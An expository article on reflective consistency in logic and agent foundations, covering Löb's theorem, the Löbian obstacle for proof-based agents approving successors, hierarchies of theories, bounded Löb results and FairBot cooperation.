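# Reflective consistency: whether an agent can trust its own reasoning

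## What it means for a reasoner to trust itself

An agent is reflectively consistent if it examines its own way of reasoning or deciding, endorses it and does not want to replace it. The agent may be a person, a machine or an idealised reasoner in a mathematical model. Part of the subject goes back to 1931, when Kurt Gödel published his theorems on what systems of axioms for arithmetic can and cannot prove. A more recent part grew out of the question of whether an agent could approve its own later decisions, or those of a machine it builds. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, recall that this work began with agents that must prove that an action meets some criterion before they take it, and that Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, was an obstacle.

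Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives a simple case adapted from work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. A machine M reasons from a fixed set of axioms and may perform a certain action only when it has verified a sentence φ. (For illustration, φ might be the statement that a control program never opens two valves at once.) M builds an assistant that searches for proofs using the same axioms and rules and sends a signal when it has proved φ. When the signal arrives, M still cannot act, even though it knows exactly how the assistant works. The signal establishes that φ has a proof, but M must establish φ itself. To infer φ from the existence of a proof, M needs the statement "if φ has a proof from these axioms, then φ", which its axioms yield only if they already yield φ. M can only fetch the proof and check it line by line, although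 it already knows the check will succeed.

The puzzle also arises without the assistant. M might find a short argument that a proof of φ exists, along with a procedure for writing it out, even though the proof is too long for any machine to write. M is then in the same position towards its own reasoning as it was towards the assistant's.

A designer of M will want to change its instructions so that it may act on either φ or "φ has a proof". Weaver agrees that this settles both cases, but it does not settle some others, for reasons that depend on exactly what the axioms fail to prove.

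### Two senses of reflective consistency

Reflective consistency can apply to a reasoner's conclusions or to its decisions. A reasoner has self-trust, which M lacks, if it endorses whatever its own reasoning yields, including conclusions it has not reached yet. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent using it to decide whether to switch to a different rule would choose not to switch.

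A reasoner can have either kind of trust without the other. A chess player may be sure of every line she calculates and still wish she didn't accept every sacrifice. An accounts clerk, whom M resembles, may follow the rule "pay only against an invoice I have checked" and know of no better rule, without claiming that every invoice he will ever check is genuine.

Reflective stability is a stronger property than reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it will build only successors that think the same way in that respect. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on *reflective stability* gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility passes a threshold. A satisficer will approve another satisficer, so it is reflectively consistent. But it may equally approve an agent that maximises expected utility, since building one can also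 be expected to pass the threshold, so it is not reflectively stable.

Neither question arises for an agent that stands outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with a character named Alexei, who plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the screen. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Alexei's formal counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so nothing like AIXI appears in the environments it considers.

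Emmy, the other character, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is made of the same material as everything else in it, and the action she is going to take is "just another fact about the environment". The same is true of what her future self will do. If Emmy plans to do one thing today and decide the rest tomorrow, her plan includes a reasoner built like her reaching a conclusion and acting on it, and she has to judge whether that conclusion will be right. Whether she can trust herself is then an ordinary question of fact. Her decision rule is also a mechanism she can alter, so keeping it is a choice like any other. M and its assistant are a very small example of Emmy's situation, because the signal is an event in M's surroundings and what M concludes from it depends on what M can establish about its own axioms.

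### Theories, and how arithmetic can describe proofs

A theory, or formal system, consists of axioms and rules of inference. An algorithm can decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules, so a program can list the theorems one by one. In the usual theory of whole numbers, x + 0 = x is an axiom and 0 + x = x is a theorem. "T proves φ" means that φ is a theorem of T.

That usual theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, are a few basic ones for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. By induction, if 0 has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. PA uses induction to prove that 0 + x = x. There are infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula, but checking whether a sentence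 is one of them is routine.

PA's formulas are only about numbers, but they can describe proofs if we give every formula a number. For example, if the symbol 0 has code 1 and the symbol = has code 2, the formula 0 = 0 can have the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it can have a number too. We can then calculate whether the number p codes a correct proof of the formula with number x, and a formula of arithmetic can express this relation between p and x.

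The provability predicate is written □, and □φ is the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in T". For example, □(0 = 0) is true, and PA proves it, since we can write down a proof of 0 = 0 and compute its code.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. For example, PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 is inconsistent. Since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, a theory is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. If ⊥ stands for 0 = 1, the formula ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of T.

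Soundness also requires every theorem to be true. For arithmetic, this means true of the ordinary whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call the standard model. A theory can be consistent without being sound. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, uses the example of PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". No ordinary number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, so the axiom is false. Yet adding it to PA produces no contradiction, as Gödel's theorem, discussed below, implies. The theory therefore has only nonstandard models, which contain elements beyond the ordinary numbers, one of which serves as the code for the nonexistent proof.

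No single sentence in the language of T expresses that T is sound, because it would need a definition of truth for that language, and Alfred Tarski showed that truth for the language can't be defined within it. Logicians instead use the soundness schema, which consists of all sentences □φ → φ, one for each sentence φ. The statement M was missing is one of these, and so is the consistency of T, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

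### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, written ¬□⊥.

The theorem concerns only what one can derive in T. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, it does not rule out a conclusive argument for T's consistency by other means, and mathematicians have such an argument for many theories. The theorem also explains Halbach's example. If adding "PA is inconsistent" to PA led to a contradiction, PA would prove its own consistency, which it does not.

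Löb's theorem grew out of a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had worked with a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, which turned out to be true and unprovable. Henkin asked whether a sentence H that PA proves equivalent to its own provability (H ↔ □H) is provable. H could be provable and true, or unprovable and false, and neither possibility is obviously contradictory. Martin Löb answered the question three years later by proving a more general result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* relates.

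Löb's theorem: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Henkin's sentence H is therefore provable, because H is constructed so that PA proves □H → H. By the same theorem, T proves □φ → φ, an instance of its own soundness schema, only if it proves φ. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians who accept PA will agree that if PA proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. But PA itself proves that conditional only if it proves the conjecture.

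### The proof

Löb identified three facts about □, now called the derivability conditions. They replaced a more complicated set that Hilbert and Bernays had used in 1939.

- D1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. (A proof of φ has a particular code number, and T can check that number.)
- D2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). (Put a proof of φ → ψ next to a proof of φ, add one step, and the result is a proof of ψ.)
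- D3. T proves □φ → □□φ. (This is D1 again, with T itself now carrying out the argument.)

The proof also needs a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Such an L exists for every φ because of the diagonal lemma, Gödel's technique of self-reference. The lemma takes any formula with a blank for a code number and produces a sentence equivalent to that formula with the sentence's own code number in the blank.

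Suppose now that T proves □φ → φ. Each line below is a theorem of T.

1. L → (□L → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. □L → □□L, which is D3.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, the supposition.
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, from line 8 and the other half of the equivalence.
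10. □L, from line 9 by D1.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ. The proof first uses the supposition at line 7, and T proves φ at line 11.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. If T proves its own consistency, it proves □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem it then proves ⊥, so it is inconsistent. The argument can also be carried out inside PA, which proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ. An agent that reasons in PA can therefore derive this limit on its own reasoning, but doing so does not let the agent avoid it.

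A consistent T cannot prove the full schema even if its designer chooses an unusual provability predicate that satisfies D1 but not D2 or D3. Halbach shows this with a shorter argument. Let G be Gödel's sentence, with G ↔ ¬□G. T proves □G → ¬G from the equivalence and □G → G from the schema. Together these give ¬□G, which is equivalent to G. So T proves G, and by D1 it also proves □G, which contradicts ¬□G. Löb's theorem needs D2 and D3 as well because it gives a more precise result about each single instance of the schema.

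The theorem affects decisions as well as beliefs once an agent reasons about its own output. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. Its program searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. It takes the $5 if the search finds one and the $10 otherwise. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose φ has a proof. A long enough search finds it, so the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. The clause about the $10 is also true, because logic counts a conditional with a false "if" part as true. So φ holds. The agent's theory can derive all this from the program alone, so it proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the smaller bill. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof, although every step is valid, and giving the agent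 more time to think does not help.

### Accepting each proof and affirming them all

Löb's theorem does not interfere with M's ordinary reasoning. When M has checked each line of a proof of φ, it accepts φ without needing prior assurance that its proofs are reliable in general. The soundness schema, by contrast, is a claim about proofs M has not seen, and it covers sentences that may turn out to have no proof. M can believe what it proves without being able to derive that this practice never leads it to a false belief.

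The change to M's instructions allowed M to treat □φ as if it were φ. Seen from outside, this is safe under a mild condition, that T proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with a certain checkable property". Since □φ has that form, whenever such a T proves □φ, a proof of φ exists, and the permission only saves M the work of finding it. But M's axioms do not justify the permission, which M has because its designer gave it.

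Weaver describes two situations in which even this permission is too narrow. In one, M can prove "φ or □φ" but can't prove either half, so it may not act, even though proving either half would permit the action.

The other situation concerns a claim about all numbers. Let A(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". M can show, in T, that every instance of A has a proof. If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, a finite calculation confirms this, and the calculation is a proof of A(n). If n does code such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). But if T is consistent, M cannot go on to conclude that A(n) holds for all n, because that would prove the consistency of T, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The argument works for every theory that contains PA, so giving M stronger axioms would not remove this gap.

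## Why an agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve its equal

Weaver's machine M had an assistant that only reported proofs. The problem is more serious when the assistant can act, because M must then decide whether to build something whose behaviour will depend on proofs M has never seen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Löbian obstacle is that an agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that reasons in an equally strong theory.

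### A parent and its successor

In the model, an agent A1 has a goal G and can build another agent, A0, with the same goal. Both agents reason in a theory T, which contains PA. Under their shared action criterion, an agent may act only after proving in T that the action leads either to G or to a harmless default, in which nothing important changes. An agent that finds no proof does nothing.

Self-modification is a special case of building a successor, in which the agent rewrites its own program and the new program takes over its hardware.

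Before A1 may build A0, it has to prove that doing so leads to G or to the harmless default. Let Safe(b) mean "if A0 performs the action b, the result is G or the harmless default". A1 could try to reason as follows.

1. A0 performs an action b only if it has found a proof of Safe(b) in T. (A1 knows this from A0's program.)
2. So if A0 performs b, then □Safe(b).
3. If □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
4. So if A0 performs b, the result is G or the harmless default.
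5. If A0 performs no action, nothing of importance changes.
6. So building A0 leads to G or to the harmless default.

A1 can establish every line except line 3. Lines 1, 2 and 5 are facts about a program, and T contains enough arithmetic to describe programs. Lines 4 and 6 follow by ordinary logic. But line 3 is an instance of T's soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem T proves it for an action b only if T already proves Safe(b).

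A1 could therefore complete the argument if T proved Safe(b) for every action b open to A0. But then nothing A0 could do would be harmful, and it would have no need to look for a proof before acting. The interesting successors could do harm but refrain because they find no proof of safety. If T is sound, such an A0 will never take a dangerous action, but A1 cannot prove this.

The obstacle appears even in a task that anyone could check on paper. Suppose the goal is to fill two registers, places in a computer's memory that each hold a number, with numbers that have sum 8 and product 12. A1 can do this itself by working out that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12 and then writing 2 and 6. If it instead builds A0 to choose the numbers, A1 knows that A0 will write a pair only after proving in T that the pair has the right sum and product. A1 still has to rule out that A0 will write a wrong pair, such as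 3 and 5. T proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, so if A0 also found a proof in T that 3 × 5 = 12, T would be inconsistent. To rule out 3 and 5, A1 therefore has to prove that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, it can't.

A1 could approve a simpler assistant that adds and multiplies the two candidates and writes them down only if their sum is 8 and their product is 12. A1 can prove in T that this program works, because T describes addition and multiplication directly and the proof never has to mention provability. But such an assistant can pursue only a goal whose test its maker has already written into it, whereas A1 can act on anything it can prove. A1 cannot approve an assistant that has this same ability.

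### Three principles

A1 can avoid the obstacle by giving up any one of three principles that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want a self-modifying agent to follow.

The Vingean principle is that an agent must be able to trust its successor without predicting the successor's particular actions. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who observed that an author cannot work out exactly what a character much cleverer than the author would do. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent than it is. MIRI argues for the principle in *New report*, a post announcing the paper, on the grounds that an agent that could predict its smarter successors in detail would already be as smart as they are. So A1 may reason about "every action A0 performs", but it can't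 assume it knows which actions these will be.

People and machines often trust a process in this way. *Vingean reflection*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of a chess player with a model of its own thinking. It wouldn't spend another minute on a move if it expected to use that minute trying to lose. Yet it can't know in advance what it will think, since it wouldn't need the extra minute if it did.

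Without the Vingean principle, A1 could work out that A0 will write 2 and 6, then check that these are right. It would not need line 3, but it would have done all of A0's work.

The principle also explains why this research used agents that act on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not respect the principle. An ideal maximiser has already worked out the consequences of all its options, including everything a successor would do, so the successor has nothing left to discover. A proof, by contrast, can establish something about all of a successor's actions at once. MIRI reports that Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They chose proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time. The obstacle is therefore a theorem about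 the model, and a separate argument is needed to show that it affects agents that act on good evidence without proof.

The tiling principle requires that an agent be able to approve a successor with the same design and goals, which can approve its own successor in turn, like identical tiles across a floor. Most changes an agent makes to itself will leave it largely the same. If it cannot approve even an exact copy, it is unlikely to be able to approve a copy with one improvement. Without this principle, A1 could reason in a stronger theory than A0, which would make line 3 available.

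Under the naturalistic principle, an agent reasons about itself and its successors by the same rules it uses for everything else in the world. A1 therefore treats A0 as one more object in its surroundings, and building A0 as one more action. A1 could skip line 3 if self-modification had a separate rule, requiring only that the modified agent keep obeying the same rules. Such a rule needs a boundary between self-modification and other actions, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff doubt that anyone can draw it well. It is unclear whether attaching a new processor would count as self-modification, and an agent forbidden to make some internal change could build an external device that makes the change for it.

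### The suggester and the verifier

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show how a successor could be cleverer than its parent and yet have the same design. They divide the agent into two parts. A suggester proposes an action together with a proof that the action meets the criterion. A verifier checks the proof and allows the action only if every step is valid.

The suggester may use guesswork, experience or any other method, and nobody has to trust it, because the verifier will stop a bad suggestion. A1 can therefore give A0 a far better suggester than its own and keep the same verifier. A1 then needs to understand only the verifier, which is small and familiar. The obstacle remains, however, because the verifier guarantees only that a proof of Safe(b) exists in T, which leaves A1 at line 2.

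The division works because a valid proof stays valid whatever else one learns. A suggester that conceals information can make the agent miss an opportunity, but it can't make the agent take an action that has no proof. A probability, however, can change with new evidence. Suppose an agent may accept any bet worth at least 5 on average, and its suggester proposes a bet on a fair coin that pays 12 for heads and nothing for tails. The average is 6, so the verifier approves. If the suggester has already seen the coin land tails and conceals this, the verifier has calculated correctly but approved a worthless bet. An agent that reasons with probabilities therefore needs some assurance that its verifier has seen all the relevant evidence.

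### Stronger theories and finite chains

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, recommends letting A1 accept line 3, which anyone who accepts T will find obvious. It argues that an agent can hold beliefs about its logic in addition to those it derives within the logic, including the belief that the logic is sound. The agent would then expect the conclusion of any proof to be true, whoever had found the proof, and could leave the proving to subordinates with more computing power. A reply to the post objects that the agent has now moved to a new system, which includes the soundness of the old one but not its own. Such an agent can trust others who use the old system, but still can't trust an agent with the same extra belief as itself.

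The reply is correct. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T. The schema includes general statements of the form "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)", which A1 needs if A0 has infinitely many possible actions. If A1 reasons in T+1 and A0 reasons in T, line 3 follows from A1's axioms, and A1 may build A0.

The two agents are no longer equals, however. An agent A2 that wants to build A1 needs T+2, which adds the soundness schema for T+1. An agent with T+100 can approve a successor with T+99, which can approve one with T+98, and so on. After a hundred generations the chain reaches an agent with T alone, which can approve only something weaker still.

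Combining the axioms of T+1, T+2 and all the rest gives a single theory, T+ω. An agent with T+ω can approve a successor with T+n for any whole number n, but it has to choose a particular n when it builds the successor. However large that n is, the chain then counts down from it as before. There are also theories stronger than T+ω, beginning with T+ω+1. Their labels are ordinals, which continue the count beyond the finite numbers. Every descending sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps, so the chain is finite wherever it begins.

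Each successor in such a chain can also prove less than its parent. Goodstein sequences, which Reuben Goodstein studied in the 1940s, show what kind of knowledge is lost. A sequence starts with a number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also in powers of 2. Changing every 2 to a 3 and then subtracting 1 gives the next number. That number is written in powers of 3 in the same way, and changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after it. The sequence continues with 5, 6 and so on.

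Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the first step gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, and the next gives 4 − 1 = 3. The number is now smaller than the base, so changing the base does not affect it, and each further step subtracts 1, giving 2, 1 and 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², the first step gives 3³ − 1 = 26. The next terms are 41, 60 and 83, and the sequence keeps growing for a very long time. It does reach 0, but the number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

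Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this, although PA proves it for each separate starting number and even proves that it has a proof for each. PA+1 can prove the general statement because, by its extra axioms, whatever PA proves for a number n is true of n.

Suppose A1 reasons in PA+1 and A0 in PA, and the goal is a machine that accepts any number, runs through its Goodstein sequence and eventually switches itself off. A1 can prove that a straightforward design always switches off, so it may build the machine. A0 has the same goal and can draw the same design, but it cannot prove that the machine always switches off, so it is not allowed to build it. A parent that hands the work to a weaker successor therefore gives up some of what it could have achieved.

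### What a solution would have to provide

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want a solution to meet four requirements. One is indefinite tiling, which means that the chain of successors has no built-in end. The theories T+n do not meet this requirement.

Coherent quantified belief requires an agent to believe "for all n, φ(n)" if it can establish that it would prove φ(n) for each number n. An agent that reasons in PA does not meet this requirement for Goodstein sequences, just as M did not meet it for the claim that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1.

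Reflective trust is an agent's trust in its own reasoning, which M lacked. Naturalistic trust is trust in another reasoner that the agent finds in its surroundings. If A1 learns that an agent like itself has proved φ, it should be able to conclude φ. An agent with a special rule for its own beliefs could have reflective trust without naturalistic trust, since the rule would not apply to a separate copy of the agent.

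No consistent theory that contains PA can meet the last three requirements in their plain form. Löb's theorem rules out both kinds of trust, and Gödel's rules out coherent quantified belief. A repair must therefore weaken some of the requirements, and the question is how well the weaker versions can still serve their purpose.

One repair that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reject leaves the theory alone and relaxes the action criterion. Instead of asking for a proof that b is safe, it asks for a proof that b is acceptable, where "acceptable" has this definition:

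Acceptable(b) if and only if Safe(b) or □Acceptable(b).

The diagonal lemma allows a definition that refers to itself in this way. A0 now performs b only if it has a proof of Acceptable(b). A1 can infer Acceptable(b) directly from the existence of that proof, by the second half of the definition. The hope is that every series of approvals must end in an action that is safe.

By the definition, T proves □Acceptable(b) → Acceptable(b) for every b, so Löb's theorem gives a proof of Acceptable(b) for every b, safe or not, without needing any such ending. Similarly, Henkin's sentence was provable merely because it was equivalent to its own provability. Relaxing the criterion so that A1 can build a good successor therefore makes it approve every other action too, including writing 3 and 5 into the registers or smashing them.

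### When trust between equals succeeds

Some agents that all reason in PA can still rely on one another. The post *A Simple Model of the Löbstacle* (short for "Löbian obstacle") describes an endless row of agents, now numbered upwards as A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on. On its turn, agent Aₙ chooses one of three actions.

- If it quits, it gets 0 and the game ends.
- If it explodes, it gets −10 and the game ends.
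- If it continues, it gets 2⁻ⁿ plus whatever the next agent's choice leads to.

If every agent continues, Aₙ receives 2⁻ⁿ + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + ... = 2¹⁻ⁿ, so A₀ receives 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2. Continuing forever is the best outcome for all of them, but an agent should quit if its successors are going to explode.

Each agent has a list of target payoffs and works through it from the highest down. For each target it asks of an action whether PA proves that this action pays at least that much. It takes the first action for which the answer is yes. (These are ideal agents, who always find a proof if one exists.)

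The result depends on the order of the questions. Suppose the next agent first asks whether PA proves that exploding pays at least 5. Exploding pays −10, so PA doesn't prove this, and the next agent moves on without exploding. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including this, and the next agent would explode. Since PA can't prove its own consistency, Aₙ can't prove that the next agent won't explode. The most Aₙ could then guarantee by continuing is 2⁻ⁿ − 10, which is never more than −9, while quitting guarantees 0. So if its list has any target above −9 and no higher than 0, Aₙ quits. It would have gained 2⁻ⁿ by continuing, even if the next agent then quit.

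Suppose the first question on every agent's list is about continuing, with a target a little below 2¹⁻ⁿ, and PA can prove this about the lists. Let S be the sentence "every agent continues". If PA proves S, then PA also proves that continuing gives each agent nearly 2¹⁻ⁿ. Every agent then gets a yes to its first question and continues, so S is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S, and all the agents continue.

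Löb's theorem thus produces trust here instead of preventing it, but the result depends on how the lists begin. Trust survives if an agent checks quitting just before continuing, provided the target is positive and small enough, because even if PA were inconsistent and the next agent quit, its predecessor would keep 2⁻ⁿ. Trust disappears if a question about exploding comes before the right question about continuing. This can easily happen, because an agent whose first target is higher than the whole chain can yield will try all three actions at that target, including exploding, before it reaches a target that continuing can meet. The post concludes that such circular arguments are not a robust foundation for trusting a successor. That seems right, since a designer would have to arrange each agent's search around the answer it is supposed to find.

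### Agents that search only for short proofs

A real machine can search for proofs only for a limited time, so what it does depends on whether there is a proof below a certain length. Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, so one might hope that it has no bearing on real machines.

The hope is partly justified. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof in T of at most k characters. For any particular k and every φ, T proves □ₖφ → φ, because there are only finitely many texts of at most k characters and each can be checked. If one of them is a proof of φ, T proves φ. If none is, T proves that □ₖφ is false. Either way, the conditional follows. But an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, and with this method A1 would have to examine everything A0 could possibly find before trusting A0.

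A1 would prefer a single argument that covers every search limit. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves that a version of Löb's theorem still applies to such arguments. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, for instance about an agent whose search limit is k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough.

If T proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)", there is a number k̂ such that T proves "for every k above k̂, p(k)".

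How fast f must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when it is encoded in T. Critch expects the encoded length to be roughly proportional to the original length for practical theorem-proving programs. If so, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, so a search limit of k characters is far more than enough.

The proof follows Löb's but counts the characters at each step. It uses a statement ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than the logarithm of k but sufficiently slower than f. Combining two proofs adds a fixed number of characters. Applying a general result to a particular k adds about as many characters as it takes to write k, which for a million is 20 binary digits. For large k these additions together stay below f(k), so every step of Löb's argument fits within the limit. For small k some step may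 not fit, which is why the conclusion holds only above k̂.

Suppose A1 had a general argument that, whatever A0's search limit, an action is safe if A0 finds a proof of its safety within that limit. Then, much as before, T would already prove the action safe for every limit above k̂, without referring to what A0 finds.

Critch's main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between runnable programs that can read each other's code. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. One program, FairBot, looks for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

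For large k, FairBot cooperates with its own copy, although each program's search seems to depend on the other's finishing first, which would make both searches run out and both programs defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and none of them at first gave the right answer with a valid argument. Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. T proves this implication for every k, and the bounded theorem then gives p(k) for every k above k̂.

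Critch proves a similar result for differently written programs, as long as each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, and searches far enough to allow for the length of the other's code. Earlier programs of this kind, which Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, cooperated only with opponents whose code was identical to their own, so they defected if the opponent's code had even an extra comment.

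FairBot can rely on its equal because it only needs a proof that one particular opponent will take one particular action. It never has to assume that whatever the opponent proves is true. A1, however, has to approve all of A0's possible future actions before either agent knows which ones A0 will take.

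## The view that formal proof can be repaired

Löb's theorem shows that no consistent theory T containing PA can prove the soundness schema □φ → φ for every φ, where □ stands for proof in T itself. Those who want to keep proof as the standard for action reply that an agent may not need this exact schema. A1 needed some guarantee about whatever A0 would later prove, and a slightly different guarantee might have served just as well.

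The hierarchy T+n gives supporters of this view some encouragement, since its chain of agents fails only because n eventually reaches zero. Giving up proof would also mean giving up guarantees that no later discovery can undo.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft contains two attempts to preserve trust without limiting it to a finite sequence of ever weaker theories. In Marcello Herreshoff's, each theory trusts the next in an endless sequence. In Benja Fallenstein's, a single theory trusts itself, but from the existence of a proof it can conclude only a slightly weaker statement than the one proved.

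### Theories that trust one another without end

Here, one theory trusts another if it proves the other's soundness schema. The simplest endless sequence of theories that each trust the next would be T–0, T–1, T–2 and so on, each consisting of PA and the soundness schema for the next. An agent that reasons in T–0 could build one that reasons in T–1, which could build one that reasons in T–2, and every agent in the sequence would have at least PA.

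These theories are inconsistent. Let P be the sentence "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves P. Then each theory, since it contains PA, proves that the next is inconsistent. But each theory also proves that the next is consistent, by an instance of the soundness schema. So every theory in the sequence is inconsistent, and P is true. We can formalize this argument in PA, so PA proves □P → P and therefore, by Löb's theorem, P.

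Herreshoff's sequence blocks the argument with a condition. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". ZF, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, is the usual system of axioms for sets and is much stronger than PA. T–n now consists of PA and, for every φ, the axiom

if ψ(n), then (if φ is provable in T–(n+1), then φ).

The definition looks circular, since the axioms of each theory refer to the next one and there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind.

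For any particular n, the condition makes no difference if ZF is consistent, as most mathematicians assume. To check ψ(90), one decodes the number 90 and sees whether the result is a proof of a contradiction in ZF. It isn't, and the calculation that shows this is itself a proof in PA. The same is true of every other number, so T–n proves ψ(n) and therefore trusts T–(n+1).

However, PA cannot prove the sentence Z, "for all n, ψ(n)", which amounts to the consistency of ZF. ZF proves everything that PA proves, so if PA proved Z, ZF would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The argument against the simplest sequence had to cover all the theories at once. That argument no longer works in PA, because PA can't prove that all the conditions hold.

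### Why the sequence is consistent

The consistency proof depends on the odd fact that a contradiction in ZF would make the sequence safer. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gives the argument for a closely related sequence, and it works here too.

Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the first number that codes a proof of a contradiction in it. Then ψ(n) is false. Every axiom that T–n adds to PA begins "if ψ(n)", so T–n proves only what PA proves. T–(n–1) trusts T–n, so it is equivalent to PA+1. The theory before that is equivalent to PA+2, and so on up to T–0, which is equivalent to PA+n. All these theories are consistent.

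ZF can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T–0 is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T–0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

Suppose T–0 were inconsistent. Some number would code a proof of 0 = 1 in T–0, and ZF could prove this by calculation. ZF would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T–0 is too, and so are the later theories, because T–0 proves everything they prove.

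### A false theorem

When applied to Herreshoff's sequence, the argument against the simplest sequence produces a false theorem rather than a contradiction. Let Q be the sentence "every T–n proves that Z is false".

1. Suppose PA proves Q. Then T–n, which contains PA, proves that T–(n+1) proves that Z is false.
2. Reason in T–n, and suppose that Z is true. Then ψ(n) is true, so whatever T–(n+1) proves is true.
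3. By line 1, T–(n+1) proves that Z is false. So Z is false, which contradicts the supposition in line 2.
4. T–n has therefore proved that Z is false. The same argument works for every n, so Q is true.
5. PA can follow lines 1 to 4, so it proves □Q → Q. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.

PA proves only truths about the ordinary numbers, so T–0 does prove that Z is false, meaning that some ψ(n) fails. It also proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. No contradiction follows, because a proof can use only finitely many of these. But ψ cannot fail at any ordinary number, so T–0 has only nonstandard models. Any computable sequence of theories in which each fully trusts the next has this defect.

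The false theorem could affect what an agent does. Suppose an agent that reasons with T–0 has to build a machine that eventually switches itself off. It could build one that checks the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and switches off when it finds one that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. T–0 proves that this machine will switch off, but if ZF is consistent, it never will.

The agent is more reliable about what will never happen. Suppose T–n proves that a computer will never overwrite a certain file, where a finite calculation determines the state of the file at each step. If the computer did overwrite it at step 500, PA would prove this by calculation, and T–n would be inconsistent. Since T–n is consistent, the computer will never overwrite the file.

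Fallenstein describes a sequence of theories, found with Paul Christiano, that relies on this difference. Each theory is PA plus the axiom that if ψ(n) holds, then the next theory is consistent. The theories are consistent for much the same reason as before. But this time their consistency makes all the added axioms true, so the theories are sound.

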